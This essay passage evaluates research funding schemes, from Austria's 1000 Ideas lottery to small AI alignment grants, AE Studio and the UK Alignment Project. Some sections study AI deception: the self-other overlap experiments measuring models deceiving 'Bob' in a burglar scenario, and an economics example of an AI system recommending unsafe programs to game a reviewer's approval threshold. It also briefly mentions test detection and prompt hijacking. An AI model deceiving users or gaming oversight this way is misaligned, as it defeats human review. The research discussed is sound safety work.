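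Other projects produced definite results. One team used proteins in tooth enamel to identify the sex of Bronze Age children, whose skeletons don't reveal it. Another measured the effect of the Earth's rotation on entangled photons (linked particles of light). It is too early to know whether either result will change other researchers' work. Vingre and colleagues concede that few projects can yet be called fully "groundbreaking", and many of the winners they interviewed were reluctant to use the word.

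### The funder's part in the evaluation

The FWF's *Call for Tenders for an Evaluation of the 1000 Ideas Program* invited bids under published quality standards. The FWF also released the full evaluation report, including tables that undermine some of the report's conclusions. It could have published only the summary, which suggests that it wanted more than praise.

Still, the evaluators tended to interpret ambiguous results in the programme's favour. One section is titled "Failure as a sign of program success". If successful projects show that the scheme works and failed ones show that it takes risks, hardly any result could count against it. The choice of interviewees also favoured the programme. The evaluators spoke to nine winners, some of whom they chose for high novelty or disruption scores, and to no rejected applicants. FWF staff suggested the three Board members who were interviewed.

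The FWF (2026) published its response in June and will keep 1000 Ideas as a separate programme. It promises to set criteria in advance for when to use the lottery and to report on them afterwards. It is looking at ways to involve more international reviewers, which would reduce the Board's workload and might also protect anonymity. It plans to ask grant holders about negative findings and changes of course, and will consider holding two calls a year. All this depends on its budget for 2027 to 2029. The FWF also wants to make it easier for successful projects to continue under its other programmes.

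The statement does not mention comparing the later work of lottery winners and losers. A randomised comparison like New Zealand's would avoid most of the problems with the evaluation's other comparisons, but there are still too few winners and losers for a precise answer. With 50 of each, the difference between the groups would have to be at least 0.56 standard deviations for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it, which is a lot to expect from a small grant. But the FWF adds to both groups each time it holds a draw, and it could follow them for little more than the cost of keeping records.

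## Small grants to independent alignment researchers

Austria's 1000 Ideas programme accepts only people with a research post. By contrast, some funders of AI alignment research give individuals a few tens of thousands of dollars to pursue their own ideas. One of the first was the Long-Term Future Fund, part of the effective altruism movement, a network of people who try to work out how donations can do the most good. Its parent organisation, EA Funds, says the fund made more than 820 grants, worth just under $35 million in total, between 2017 and its closure in 2026.

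### Why the fund backed particular people

The Long-Term Future Fund at first gave mostly to established organisations. New managers took over in 2018 and invited applications from small projects. The fund's *November 2018* (2018) describes their first round, in which just over half of the $95,500 still went to two established organisations. In the second round they made 21 grants worth $875,150, and the fund's *April 2019* (2019) gives their reasons for each.

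Alex Zhu, one of the managers, recommended $30,000 each for three independent researchers. Nikhil Kunapuli wanted to study how ecosystems survive mutations, hoping to learn how an AI system could explore safely. Anand Srinivasan hoped to prove limits on what a given system can represent. A program that plays Go, for example, can represent patterns on the board but not a plan to seize power. David Girardo planned to use several branches of mathematics to describe how abstract ideas build on each other. Zhu gave almost the same reasons for all three grants. He thought the researchers' directions were promising, and he learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked to them. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment, would judge the results.

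Another $30,000 went to Alex Turner, a doctoral student who had devised a way to limit an AI system's side effects. Oliver Habryka recommended the grant even though he thought this line of work was very unlikely to make much progress on the core problems of alignment. He was impressed that Turner had reviewed mathematics textbooks in public, asked for criticism early and quickly produced new ideas. Habryka added that he would probably not have recommended the grant if other researchers he trusted had not liked the work.

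Habryka argued for funding Tegan McCaslin, who had just left a group that studies the future of AI, partly because it is easier to help someone the community already knows than an outsider, who may need years to earn its trust. The Long-Term Future Fund was therefore more open to people without a post than to people it didn't know. Zhu had founded a software company with Srinivasan, and in the fund's *August 2019* (2019) he disclosed that one new grantee was living with him and another was a friend from university.

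Funders who know applicants personally have information that a short anonymous proposal can't provide, but relying on acquaintance makes them less likely to find talented people nobody in their circle has met. One former manager later expressed scepticism about a system that moved money mainly within existing social circles, with little supervision.

### Sempere's grades

The best public evidence on how these grants turned out is Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), which covers the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds.

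| Outcome | Money | Grants |
|---|---|---|
| Beat expectations | $178,500 (22%) | 6 (26%) |
| Met expectations | $147,250 (18%) | 5 (22%) |
| Fell somewhat short | $80,000 (10%) | 3 (13%) |
| Failed | $110,000 (13%) | 3 (13%) |
| Too little information to judge | $287,900 (36%) | 6 (26%) |
| All | $803,650 | 23 |

Sempere left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

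He puts the success rate at 30 to 40%, which is hard to derive from the table. Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as expected. He may have had in mind the grants that did better than expected, which were six of the 17 with enough information to grade (35%). If the six grants that could not be graded all succeeded, the share of the 23 that met expectations would rise from 48% to 74%.

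Sempere worked alone and quickly, searching Google and two online forums for each grantee and contacting few of them. At first he took a lack of search results as a sign of failure, but when he followed up some of these grants, he found work that was unpublished or hard to find. The grants too obscure to grade averaged about $48,000, compared with $30,000 for the others, so more than a third of the money has no grade.

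The grades measure how well each grant did against expectations, not how important its results were. A modest project that slightly exceeded its aims could get the same top grade as one that changed the field. The table therefore can't show how good the best grant was, which a funder hoping for a few very large successes needs to know.

Most of the money did not pay for alignment research. Of the 26 grants the fund listed in the two rounds, only those to Girardo, Kunapuli, Srinivasan and Turner clearly paid individuals to do technical alignment research. Other grants supported a forecasting website, workshops and a community centre in Moscow. Sempere kept most of his assessments private to avoid embarrassing people, and neither of the two he published is about research. One covers the Moscow centre, which survived and did as well as expected. The other covers a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles,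 who makes videos about alignment. Average views of his videos rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, but nobody knows how many viewers became researchers.

Sempere's most useful observation is that people who had already done the kind of work they proposed "seem to have done significantly better". This fits the penalty that Hill and colleagues found for scientists who move far from their earlier work. But Sempere's observation is one person's impression of a small group, and an evaluator who knows someone's good record may rate their new work generously. Sempere notes that a funder could wait for people to prove themselves unpaid before supporting them, but that this has drawbacks. One is that it favours people who can afford to work for nothing.

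### Growth, silence and closure

The fund grew quickly after the period Sempere studied. Asya Bergal, who chaired it from 2021, reports in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) that it made 34 grants from 211 applications in 2020, and 263 from 878 in the year to March 2023. Its acceptance rate rose from 16% to 30%. Its managers mostly worked on it for three to ten hours a week, and usually only one of them examined an application before the chair checked it.

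The Long-Term Future Fund published less information about its grants as their number grew. Bergal stopped requiring detailed reports because the managers were overwhelmed, and let some grantees stay anonymous. She thinks, plausibly, that this helped the fund make better grants, but it also made the grants harder to evaluate. In a discussion of the fund's 2023 grants, one manager guessed that the managers explicitly estimated costs and benefits for only 5 to 20% of grants.

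Outsiders have since evaluated the fund's managers more than its grantees. Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* recommended the fund to donors, partly because it had high-quality applicants. Nobody seems to have repeated Sempere's grant-by-grant count for later years.

The Long-Term Future Fund announced its closure in August 2026. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that the managers had other work they considered more valuable, and that many other funders now make similar grants. Grants to individuals had also caused legal difficulties for the charity that housed the fund, so its head had begun to limit which grants he would consider. About $2.8 million of the remaining money will go to existing applicants and similar projects, and $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

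The outgoing managers chose to end the fund instead of handing over its name, because they believe its record mostly reflects the judgement of particular people. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* therefore does not extend its earlier recommendation to the successor. The new fund will still support individuals, but its managers think organisations are scarcer than money and want to help people start them.

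### Regranting and the case of Timaeus

Manifund, a website for charitable funding, has run a regranting programme in AI safety every year since 2023. Its "regrantors" know the field well, mostly have other jobs, and now usually get $100,000 or more each to give away. Manifund says they can approach someone who has not applied, decide alone and get money to them in under a week. It argues that deciding alone encourages regrantors to make more speculative grants than a committee would. Thirteen regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025.

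Regrantors, like the programme directors at ARPA-E, can act on knowledge that an average score would hide. Manifund claims that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because they have contacts the professional lacks. Nobody has tested this by comparing the two on similar grants. Not all the money goes to lone researchers, as Manifund's public list includes several grants of $100,000 to small organisations.

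Manifund's best example is Timaeus, a research group that applies mathematics to alignment. In August 2023 four regrantors gave it $143,000, its first funding, about two months before it announced its existence. In 2026 Timaeus and the alignment team of Britain's AI Security Institute formed a new non-profit, Resolution. It was founded in June and its first large grant, from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), was announced in July, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* lists $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs.

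Timaeus studies singular learning theory, which deals with models that have many equally good solutions. A simple statistical model usually has one best setting of its parameters, and its errors increase in every direction from there, as the ground rises from the bottom of a bowl. A neural network has many settings that work equally well, so the bottom looks more like a system of flat valleys. The theory describes the shape of each valley with a number, λ, which is smaller for flatter valleys and simpler solutions. An ideal learner that follows the rules of probability will approximately favour the valley with the lowest value of

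F = nL + λ log n

where n is the number of training examples and L is the average error per example.

Suppose a simple solution has an error of 0.50 and a λ of 10, while a complicated one has an error of 0.49 and a λ of 60. With 1,000 examples, F is about 569 for the simple solution and 904 for the complicated one, so the learner prefers the simple one. With 100,000 examples, F is about 50,115 for the simple solution and 49,691 for the complicated one, so the learner prefers the complicated one. The theory predicts that a system can switch from one kind of solution to another as it gets more data. If developers could detect these switches, they might see when a system acquires an unwanted trait and change the data to prevent it. According to Cognitive Revolution's *Embryology of AI*, the central premise is that training data determine the geometry of the errors.

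Real networks don't learn exactly like this ideal learner. In its first progress report, Timaeus said it did not know whether the theory's predictions would hold for realistic models, or whether anyone could estimate its main quantities for large ones. By the end of 2024, it had reported a series of papers confirming key predictions, and methods that worked on models with billions of parameters.

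These are real scientific results, but they have not yet made AI systems safer in practice. In its launch announcement, Resolution acknowledges that no non-profit working on alignment theory has yet affected how developers build the most advanced systems. It expects singular learning theory to help show when to intervene in training, but not what behaviour to aim for. It also warns that all of its research bets "could fail".

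Manifund nevertheless counts the grant to Resolution as a return on its own. It calculates that if the $143,000 had bought a share of Timaeus, the share would now be worth $7.6 million, 53 times as much. That is more than the $5.2 million Manifund has budgeted for regrants since it started.

The comparison with investment is misleading. New investors who pay a higher price for a company expect to profit, but Coefficient Giving's $160 million is a cost, and if Resolution's research fails, the first grant will have helped create an expensive failure. Much of the later grant also reflects confidence in people Manifund did not fund. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes Resolution as led by Geoffrey Irving, who came from the British government's team and had earlier helped develop one of the main methods for training AI systems on human feedback.

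The large grant does show that an experienced funder thought the combined team was worth backing, and Manifund's money may well have helped Timaeus survive long enough to join it. The case also supports funding outsiders who are established experts in another field. Daniel Murfet, who led Timaeus's research, gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to apply singular learning theory to alignment. Like InnoCentive's crystallographer, he brought a tool from his own field.

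### Tools that other researchers use

Work that other people have adopted is better evidence for small grants. In July 2023, Manifund's regrantors gave $25,000 to Joseph Bloom, who had been working independently for six months, and $2,500 to Neuronpedia, which was then an online game. The two later collaborated on tools for sparse autoencoders, small networks that split an AI model's internal activity into many separate features, which people can often interpret. Bloom released SAE Lens, a software library for working with these networks, and Neuronpedia became a platform that researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic use.

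Neither grant paid for the invention of sparse autoencoders, but tools that make a new method easy to use can change what a field can do, which is part of what "breakthrough" means here. Together, the two grants came to less than a single grant to one of Zhu's three researchers. How much difference they made is less certain, since Bloom had already supported himself for six months and might have found money elsewhere. Manifund credits its regrantors but does not mention who gave the researchers technical advice.

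The third tool, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, tests models for dangerous knowledge. Researchers on unlearning use it to check whether they have removed that knowledge from a model. Two newcomers, a doctoral student and an undergraduate, ran the project under supervision, and $190,000 from Manifund paid consultants to help write about 3,600 questions. The regrantor was Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who also helped lead the project and was the senior author of the resulting paper.

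Manifund picked these examples after the fact, with help from an AI model that ranked its past grants. It argues in its announcement that a few successes can prove a programme's value, because one great success can outweigh many failures. That is true if someone has measured the success and counted the cost of the rest of the programme. Bloom and Neuronpedia have better evidence of success than Timaeus does, because people outside Manifund chose to use their work.

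### Working alone or with a mentor

Independent researchers have to arrange much of what an employer would provide. Robert Long, an expert on AI consciousness, was working without an employer in 2023. Joel Becker, a regrantor, was astonished that Long was unsure whether even to ask an AI company for a desk and access to its models. Someone working alone may have no colleague to suggest this. Becker gave Long $7,200 so he could spend five weeks on research instead of applying for jobs. Long called the grant "absolutely clutch", and a year later founded an organisation that tests AI systems for signs of welfare.

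Short grants make this worse. Habryka wrote in his case for McCaslin that researchers with little money in reserve go into an "emergency mode" in which they look for income instead of learning or changing their minds. Bergal reported in 2023 that the Long-Term Future Fund had historically taken an average of 54 days to answer applications, although half the answers between January 2022 and April 2023 came within 29 days. At the 54-day average, someone on a six-month grant would have to apply for the next one after about four months to avoid a gap in pay, which leaves a person new to the field very little time to produce results. A university post doesn't remove money worries, either. Sören Mindermann, a doctoral student at Oxford with a stipend of £15,000, told the fund that he was losing time to comparing prices and waiting for health care.

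Feedback is also scarce. Habryka thought that funders in effective altruism gave little feedback to the people they supported or rejected, usually for lack of time. The fund tried to make up for this by connecting some grantees to established researchers. Habryka (2019) describes a $10,000 grant to Joe Collman for a solo project under the guidance of David Krueger, an academic researcher. In the same round, the fund gave $30,000 to John Wentworth, later a judge in the AI Alignment Awards. Wentworth was independent, but he had already presented his ideas at a MIRI summer programme and discussed them with leading researchers online.

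Mentored programmes provide this kind of contact from the start. AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into teams that work on a research question, mostly online, and then meet for about a week. It received $41,000 from the fund in August 2019 for 25 to 30 participants, or roughly $1,500 each, compared with $30,000 for one independent researcher. Its first two camps had led to two conference papers, several pieces of software and about ten blog posts. The organisers called this evidence anecdotal and said that the participants' and advisers' time was worth more than the money spent.

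MATS, a more intensive programme, pairs promising newcomers with established alignment researchers for several months. Bergal named it among the fund's great grants. But even a high employment rate among its alumni would not show that the mentoring worked, because a selective programme admits people who would probably have done well anyway. MATS could test the mentoring's effect by comparing applicants it narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected.

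Small grants often go to researchers who also have a mentor. Manifund is more enthusiastic about funding people whom its regrantor Evan Hubinger mentored at MATS than about funding MATS itself, because the individuals have less money and are less visible. Hubinger has worked with them for months, so he has far more evidence about them than a proposal would provide. If one of them later makes a discovery, though, it will be hard to separate the grant's contribution from those of the programme and the mentor.

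Resolution's founders also argue that groups working apart may share ideas only every six months, and that very powerful AI could arrive after just a few such exchanges. They therefore want researchers with different approaches in one building. However, Resolution does not plan to hire people who need substantial mentoring, and it admits that recruiting experienced researchers may reduce opportunities for beginners. If other large organisations do the same, small grants and mentored programmes will matter more as ways into the field.

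### What a proper success rate would need

An evaluator would have to start with a complete list of research grants from a given period, excluding grants for events, videos and training. Before looking at the results, the evaluator would define success, for instance as a method or tool that at least three unconnected groups are using five years later. Every grantee would need to answer a short questionnaire, since Sempere found that a web search misses some of the work. Judges who did not know the grantees would then grade the results.

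The sample would have to be large. If one grant in 100 leads to a widely used method, a set of 23 grants has only a 21% chance of including at least one such success. A set of 820 would include about eight, and the evaluator could then conclude that the true rate was probably between 0.4% and 1.9%. A funder could use that range to estimate roughly what each success costs, but it would be too wide to show whether independent researchers do better than mentored ones.

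The grantees' success rate also needs to be compared with that of people who did not get the money. The Long-Term Future Fund did not fund about 600 applications in the year to March 2023. Some of those applicants will have done the same research with other support, and some will have left the field. With applicants' permission, the fund has passed most of its open applications to Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several donors choose projects together. Lightcone Commons could ask rejected applicants for permission to contact them again in five years.

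## Bringing other fields into alignment: AE Studio and the Alignment Project

Small grants to individuals often went to people whom alignment funders already knew. Two larger efforts have drawn on people from other fields. AE Studio, a software consultancy that also develops brain–computer interfaces, began working on alignment in 2023 and has its own staff try ideas that it thinks others have overlooked. The UK government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund that pays economists, physicists and others to apply the methods of their own fields to alignment.

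### The case for trying many neglected ideas

AE Studio argues that the space of possible research directions is vast and mostly unexplored, while people and money concentrate on a few agendas. Each neglected idea may have little chance of mattering, but a group that tries enough of them will probably find one that works. In 2023 the company illustrated this with a formula. If n approaches each have an independent chance p of being crucial, the chance that at least one of them is crucial is

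1 − (1 − p)^n

With 100 approaches at 1% each, the answer is 63%. With 1,000 it is over 99%.

The 1% is a guess, and the conclusion depends on it. If each approach has a 0.1% chance instead, the chance that a list of 100 includes a crucial idea is only about 10%. The formula also ignores the risk that nobody recognises the idea. If a trial would reveal a good idea's worth one time in five, the 63% falls to 18%. The chances aren't independent, either. AE Studio's first list of ten approaches ranged from copying the brain's mechanisms for empathy to lobbying governments for research money, but three of the ten relied on much better brain–computer interfaces.

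### When neglect is deserved

Experts may ignore an idea because they have considered it and found it unpromising. An AE Studio researcher made this point in 2023, after a reader of the company's plan proposed a new design for language models with separate components to keep track of each person in a conversation. The researcher doubted that such a model could compete with the leading systems, and remarked that some approaches are neglected for a good reason. That must be true of some of AE Studio's own ideas too. A funder can ask why nobody is working on an idea. If the reason is that few alignment researchers know neuroscience, a company that employs neuroscientists has a real opportunity. If the reason is a known flaw, the idea's chance of success is probably far below 1%.

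The same reader also objected that some neglected ideas could do harm. One of AE Studio's proposals was to train AI systems on signals from people's brains, which might teach a system to manipulate the signals instead of serving the person. The same formula applies to harm. If each of 100 approaches has a 0.5% chance of doing serious damage, there is a 39% chance that at least one will.

AE Studio replied that it took these risks seriously, and that anything it added to AI capabilities would be negligible compared with what the industry was already doing. That reply is less reassuring now that the company has come to believe alignment methods will last only if they also make models more capable, because further training would otherwise remove them. Developers would readily adopt such a method, but it would also speed up the technology it is meant to make safe.

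### Self-other overlap

AE Studio's best-known result borrows from research on empathy. When people think about others, their brains seem to reuse some of the activity with which they represent themselves. Unusually altruistic people show more of this overlap, and people with psychopathic traits show less. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, tried to create a similar overlap in language models to make them more honest. The training has four steps:

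1. Give the model a prompt about itself, in which it plans to steal an item and has to suggest a room to itself.
2. Give it the same prompt about someone called Bob.
3. Record the model's internal activity at one chosen layer for each prompt, and average the squared differences.
4. Adjust the model slightly to make that average smaller, and repeat.

If the layer had only two values, and these were 0.5 and 0.2 for the first prompt and 0.1 and 0.4 for the second, the average squared difference would be (0.4² + 0.2²) / 2 = 0.10. The training never shows the model an honest answer. The researchers hope that a model that handles Bob's request like its own will send Bob to the room it would choose for itself.

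In the main test, the model shares a house with Bob, a burglar. One room contains a cheap object and another contains an expensive one that both want to steal. Bob asks where the expensive object is, and the model deceives him if it recommends the room with the cheap one. Carauleanu and colleagues trained each model five times and tested each trained version on 250 variants of the story, with objects and rooms that had not appeared in training. They also tried two less similar stories, about a treasure hunt and an escape room. The table gives the share of deceptive answers before and after training, and scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of general ability.

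| Model | Burglar | Treasure hunt | Escape room | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 74% → 17% | 100% → 100% | 99% → 59% | 7.3 → 7.3 |
| Gemma, 27 billion | 100% → 9% | 100% → 0% | 99% → 7% | 8.8 → 8.4 |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% → 3% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 9.0 → 8.5 |

Asking the models to be honest with Bob made almost no difference. All 15 training runs together took about 65 minutes on one chip. To check that the models could still tell themselves from Bob, the researchers described a case in which the model and Bob had seen an object in different places, and asked where Bob thought it was. Mistral and Gemma always answered correctly, and CalmeRys did so 95% of the time.

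The researchers also tried the method in a simple game where one agent earned rewards for luring another to a decoy. After similar training, with those rewards still in place, the agent behaved much more like one that had never had a reason to deceive.

These effects are large, but they don't show that the language models became honest in general. The burglar prompt tells the model that it wants to keep the object from others, so a deceptive answer may only be competent role-play. The honest answer is also the room the model would pick for itself, so a model that had learned to name the expensive object's room, no matter who asked or why, would do just as well. Testing a Bob who wants the cheap object would help, since an honest answer would then differ from the model's own choice.

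The evidence that overlap caused the improvement is mixed too. In Gemma, deceptive answers fell by 91 percentage points, but the researchers' first measure of overlap, taken across the whole model, did not change. They then measured a different set of layers and found the expected increase. The starting rates of deception may also depend on details of the experiment. For Mistral, the conference abstract of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* reports a fall from 95.2% to 15.9%, while the later version reports a fall from 73.6% to about 17%.

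One admirer of the method pointed out online that an AI system still needs to distinguish itself from its users, since someone who asks it for a sandwich does not want it to make one for itself. A critic argued that a system able to reflect on its own values might decide to undo the training. Carauleanu and colleagues acknowledge that they used simplified scenarios and propose testing the method on models that conceal their intentions over long periods.

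Although the idea came from another field, Marc Carauleanu, who led the work, already had experience in alignment. According to the Foresight Institute's *Self-Other Overlap*, he had researched deception at a Stanford programme on existential risks, and had studied the relevance of cognitive science to alignment with money from the Long-Term Future Fund. A better example of outsiders' success came before AE Studio had an alignment programme. Two of its engineers with no background in the subject studied how hidden instructions can hijack a language model, and won the best paper award at a 2022 workshop on machine-learning safety.

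### AE Studio's other work

AE Studio's researchers have also worked with the Princeton neuroscientist Michael Graziano on networks that learn to predict their own internal activity. Carauleanu and colleagues cite this work as evidence that self-modelling can make a network simpler and more predictable. A newer method, Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules, is meant to confine dangerous knowledge to parts of a model that developers can switch off. The American defence department's AI office has classed it as "awardable", which makes it eligible for a contract but doesn't show that it works. The company also features press coverage of a study in which AI agents shared secrets when other agents offered to help them.

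By November 2026 AE Studio's collaborators included researchers from Anthropic and Redwood Research, two established alignment groups, which is a sign that insiders take the company seriously. But to judge its strategy of trying many ideas, one would also have to count the ideas it dropped and see which of the others were adopted by outside researchers.

### How the Alignment Project chose its grantees

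AE Studio picks the ideas itself, whereas the UK AI Security Institute listed problems and invited experts to propose ways to solve them. *Our priority research areas* sorts the problems by discipline, so an economist can go straight to the economics questions. According to *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, the institute deliberately chose areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. InnoCentive's staff did similar work when they rewrote firms' problems so that outsiders could understand them, although few of the institute's questions have answers that a laboratory could check.

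The fund opened in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and charities. Later contributions, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, raised the total to £27 million. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about 7.5% of the applications. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

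*The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets out the process. Applicants first described the problem and their approach in up to 500 words, with a timetable, a short budget and a list of relevant earlier work. The institute asked whether each proposal was:

- relevant to alignment
- feasible
- innovative, going beyond small improvements to existing work
- actionable, with clear results that others could use
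- in the hands of a team with the expertise and record to carry it out

Proposals had to meet all five criteria, so a bold idea could not make up for an unproven team. The institute's own specialists judged applications for the shortlist, and they would have rejected any approach they thought mistaken. The timetable allowed one week between the deadline and the shortlist, so they can't have spent long on each of the 800 applications.

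Each shortlisted applicant then spent three or four weeks improving the proposal with one of these specialists, called a research sponsor. A separate panel assessed the revised proposals, so that sponsors would not judge work they had helped to write. About 59% of the shortlisted proposals won funding, so most rejections came at the quick first reading.

The sponsor is available to discuss ideas with the grantee during the project, typically through monthly calls. This help might reduce the pivot penalty, because a physicist can find out early that alignment researchers have already tried an idea. Grantees can also get free computing.

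The Alignment Project's rules suit established experts from other fields better than people without an institutional job. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) says lead applicants need an employment contract with the organisation that receives the grant, which rules out most doctoral students. The project welcomes independent researchers but expects to pair them with a host organisation. Career changers with no evidence of relevant work are less likely to be funded. The institute normally pays monthly in arrears, which a university can manage more easily than someone living on savings.

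### Who won

According to the institute's announcement, the projects cover mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, among other fields. The announcement does not give the number of grantees who were new to alignment or worked outside an institution. The most publicized grantees all belong to institutions, but they are a poor sample because universities issue press releases and independent researchers usually don't.

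Some of the grantees are not outsiders. One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who also advises the Alignment Project. The ELLIS Institute (2026) in Germany won two years of funding for AI researchers to study whether models can detect when someone is testing them.

Other grantees come from fields further from alignment. TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026) announces a grant to two economists for a project on misalignment and trust between people and AI systems. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two projects involving its management science department. One will build a general mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system, and the other will study what data an AI system needs to reflect people's honest preferences.

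### What economics can add

Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who study mechanism design and information design. Mechanism design is about choosing rules that lead self-interested people to behave well. Information design is about who should learn what, and how much one party can gain by controlling what another knows.

A standard result in information design shows how this could apply to AI. Suppose an AI system writes 100 programs, of which 30 are safe, and aims to get a human reviewer to approve as many as possible. The reviewer can't inspect the programs but knows how the system decides what to recommend. She approves a recommended program if it is at least 50% likely to be safe. The system's best strategy is to recommend all 30 safe programs and 30 unsafe ones. The reviewer approves all 60, half of them unsafe, without making a reasoning error. If she requires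 90% instead, the system can include only three unsafe programs. Economists can work out such limits even for a system that is trying to mislead people, if its aims and the reviewer's knowledge match their assumptions.

Bergemann and Morris plan to model how a system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time. They will also study "memory design", which has no close equivalent among people, because a developer can make an AI system forget. For example, the developer could question two copies that have no memory of each other's answers and compare what they report, whereas a human witness would remember the first interview. The risk is that real AI systems may not fit the theory, which assumes agents that pursue definite goals consistently.

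### What physics can add

Eva Silverstein, a theoretical physicist at Stanford, is working with Surya Ganguli on making the results of training more predictable. Open Philanthropy had already funded Ganguli's research on understanding AI models from the inside, so he is not a newcomer.

Singular learning theory, which Timaeus studies, pictures a model's many low-error settings as valleys. Some of them may lead to bad behaviour in new situations. The usual training methods resemble a ball that rolls downhill with friction and stops in one of these valleys, but nobody can predict which. Energy Conserving Descent, which Silverstein developed with G. Bruno De Luca, removes the friction. The ball's total energy stays constant:

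H(Π, Θ) = E

Here Θ is the ball's position (the model's settings), Π is its momentum, H is the formula for its energy and E is a fixed number. The ball never comes to rest, but physicists can calculate how much time it will spend in each region, and can choose H so that it spends most of its time where errors are low.

Suppose, as a simplification, that the chance of ending at a solution is proportional to 1 / error^k, where the developer chooses k. If two otherwise similar solutions have errors of 0.1 and 0.2, the first is twice as likely when k is 1 and 32 times as likely when k is 5. *Improving Energy Conserving Descent for Machine Learning* (2023) introduced a setting that concentrates results at low error in this way. On small and medium-sized tests, the method was competitive with the better of two standard methods.

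The grant will pay for larger tests. *Optimizers for Stabilizing Likelihood-free Inference* (2025) explains that the predicted distribution applies only after the motion has thoroughly mixed. A large model might take too long to reach that point. Knowing where training will end also does not reveal which solutions are aligned. Silverstein and Ganguli hope to steer training towards complex, aligned solutions and away from simpler, misaligned ones, but the two kinds could have equally low errors, and someone else may have to find a way to tell them apart.

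### The second round and early results

In February 2026 the institute expected to open a second round that summer. By August, *The Alignment Project* said that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason. The institute's alignment team had joined Timaeus in June to form Resolution, and this change may have left fewer specialists to advise grantees.

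It is too soon to judge the first round. According to *How to apply*, projects last 6 to 24 months, with a default of one year, and each must end with an evaluation report. One early paper, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), acknowledges funding from the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving. It concerns alignment training done between a model's general training and its final adjustment, a method OpenAI and Anthropic have also studied. Work that builds on an existing method can be ready within months, but an economist or physicist new to alignment may need much of the first year to learn which questions are still open.

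## How alignment funders could divide money between established agendas and exploration

The Alignment Project's £27 million is a small part of the money now going into AI safety, most of which comes from one organisation, Coefficient Giving. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the training of new researchers in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

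### Where the money goes now

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates what the main philanthropic funders give to AI safety:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M |
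| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | $40M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M |
| BlueDot Impact, GTR AI Safety Fund, Manifund and Transformative AI Fund | $7M | $33M |

These figures add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Many are guesses; the OpenAI Foundation, for instance, has not published a list of its safety grants. Some money is counted twice because funders give to each other. The totals include policy work and security as well as alignment research, but not what AI companies spend on their own safety research. Coefficient Giving's 2025 figure is higher here than in its own account because Manifund added up two whole funds, one of which also covers other catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives a third figure of over $1 billion, which covers all its causes.

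Manifund also runs Trace, a public database of grants. *Announcing Trace* reported that the database covered $2.8 billion and more than 4,500 grants in August 2026. By November, it covered $3.5 billion and more than 4,900 grants. Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the subject labels, and that the totals for funders who don't report their donations are guesses. The labels sort grants by cause, so they can't show how much money goes to exploratory research.

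The best available clue is the size and type of recipient. The four funders in the last row of the table give mainly to individuals and small new projects, and their $33 million is about 2% of the 2026 total. Adding everything from Lightcone Commons and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which support projects of many sizes, raises the share to about 6%. Larger funders also make some small grants, so 2% to 6% is only a rough range.

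Small grants are not necessarily exploratory. By November, BlueDot Impact had made 1,181 "rapid grants" averaging about $3,000. It had also made 95 grants averaging about $59,000 to people changing careers, many of whom may join established agendas. Large funders also support unusual work. Just 12 days after the first conversation, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, start an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety.

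Coefficient Giving's preferences are clearer in the call for technical research it issued in 2025, when it was called Open Philanthropy. The *TAIS RFP* lists 21 research areas and marks seven as favourites. It sets a high bar for three others: AI designs that are easier to understand, conceptual work on AI risk, and "moonshots", or entirely new agendas for aligning superintelligent AI. It advises applicants who can choose between areas to avoid those three. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* welcomed newcomers to apply for the roughly $40 million on offer, but the funder mostly wanted them to work on problems it had already chosen.

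### Models of divided research effort

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher pointed out that extra people help less as a method becomes crowded, so some scientists should use a less promising method even if everyone agrees that another is better.

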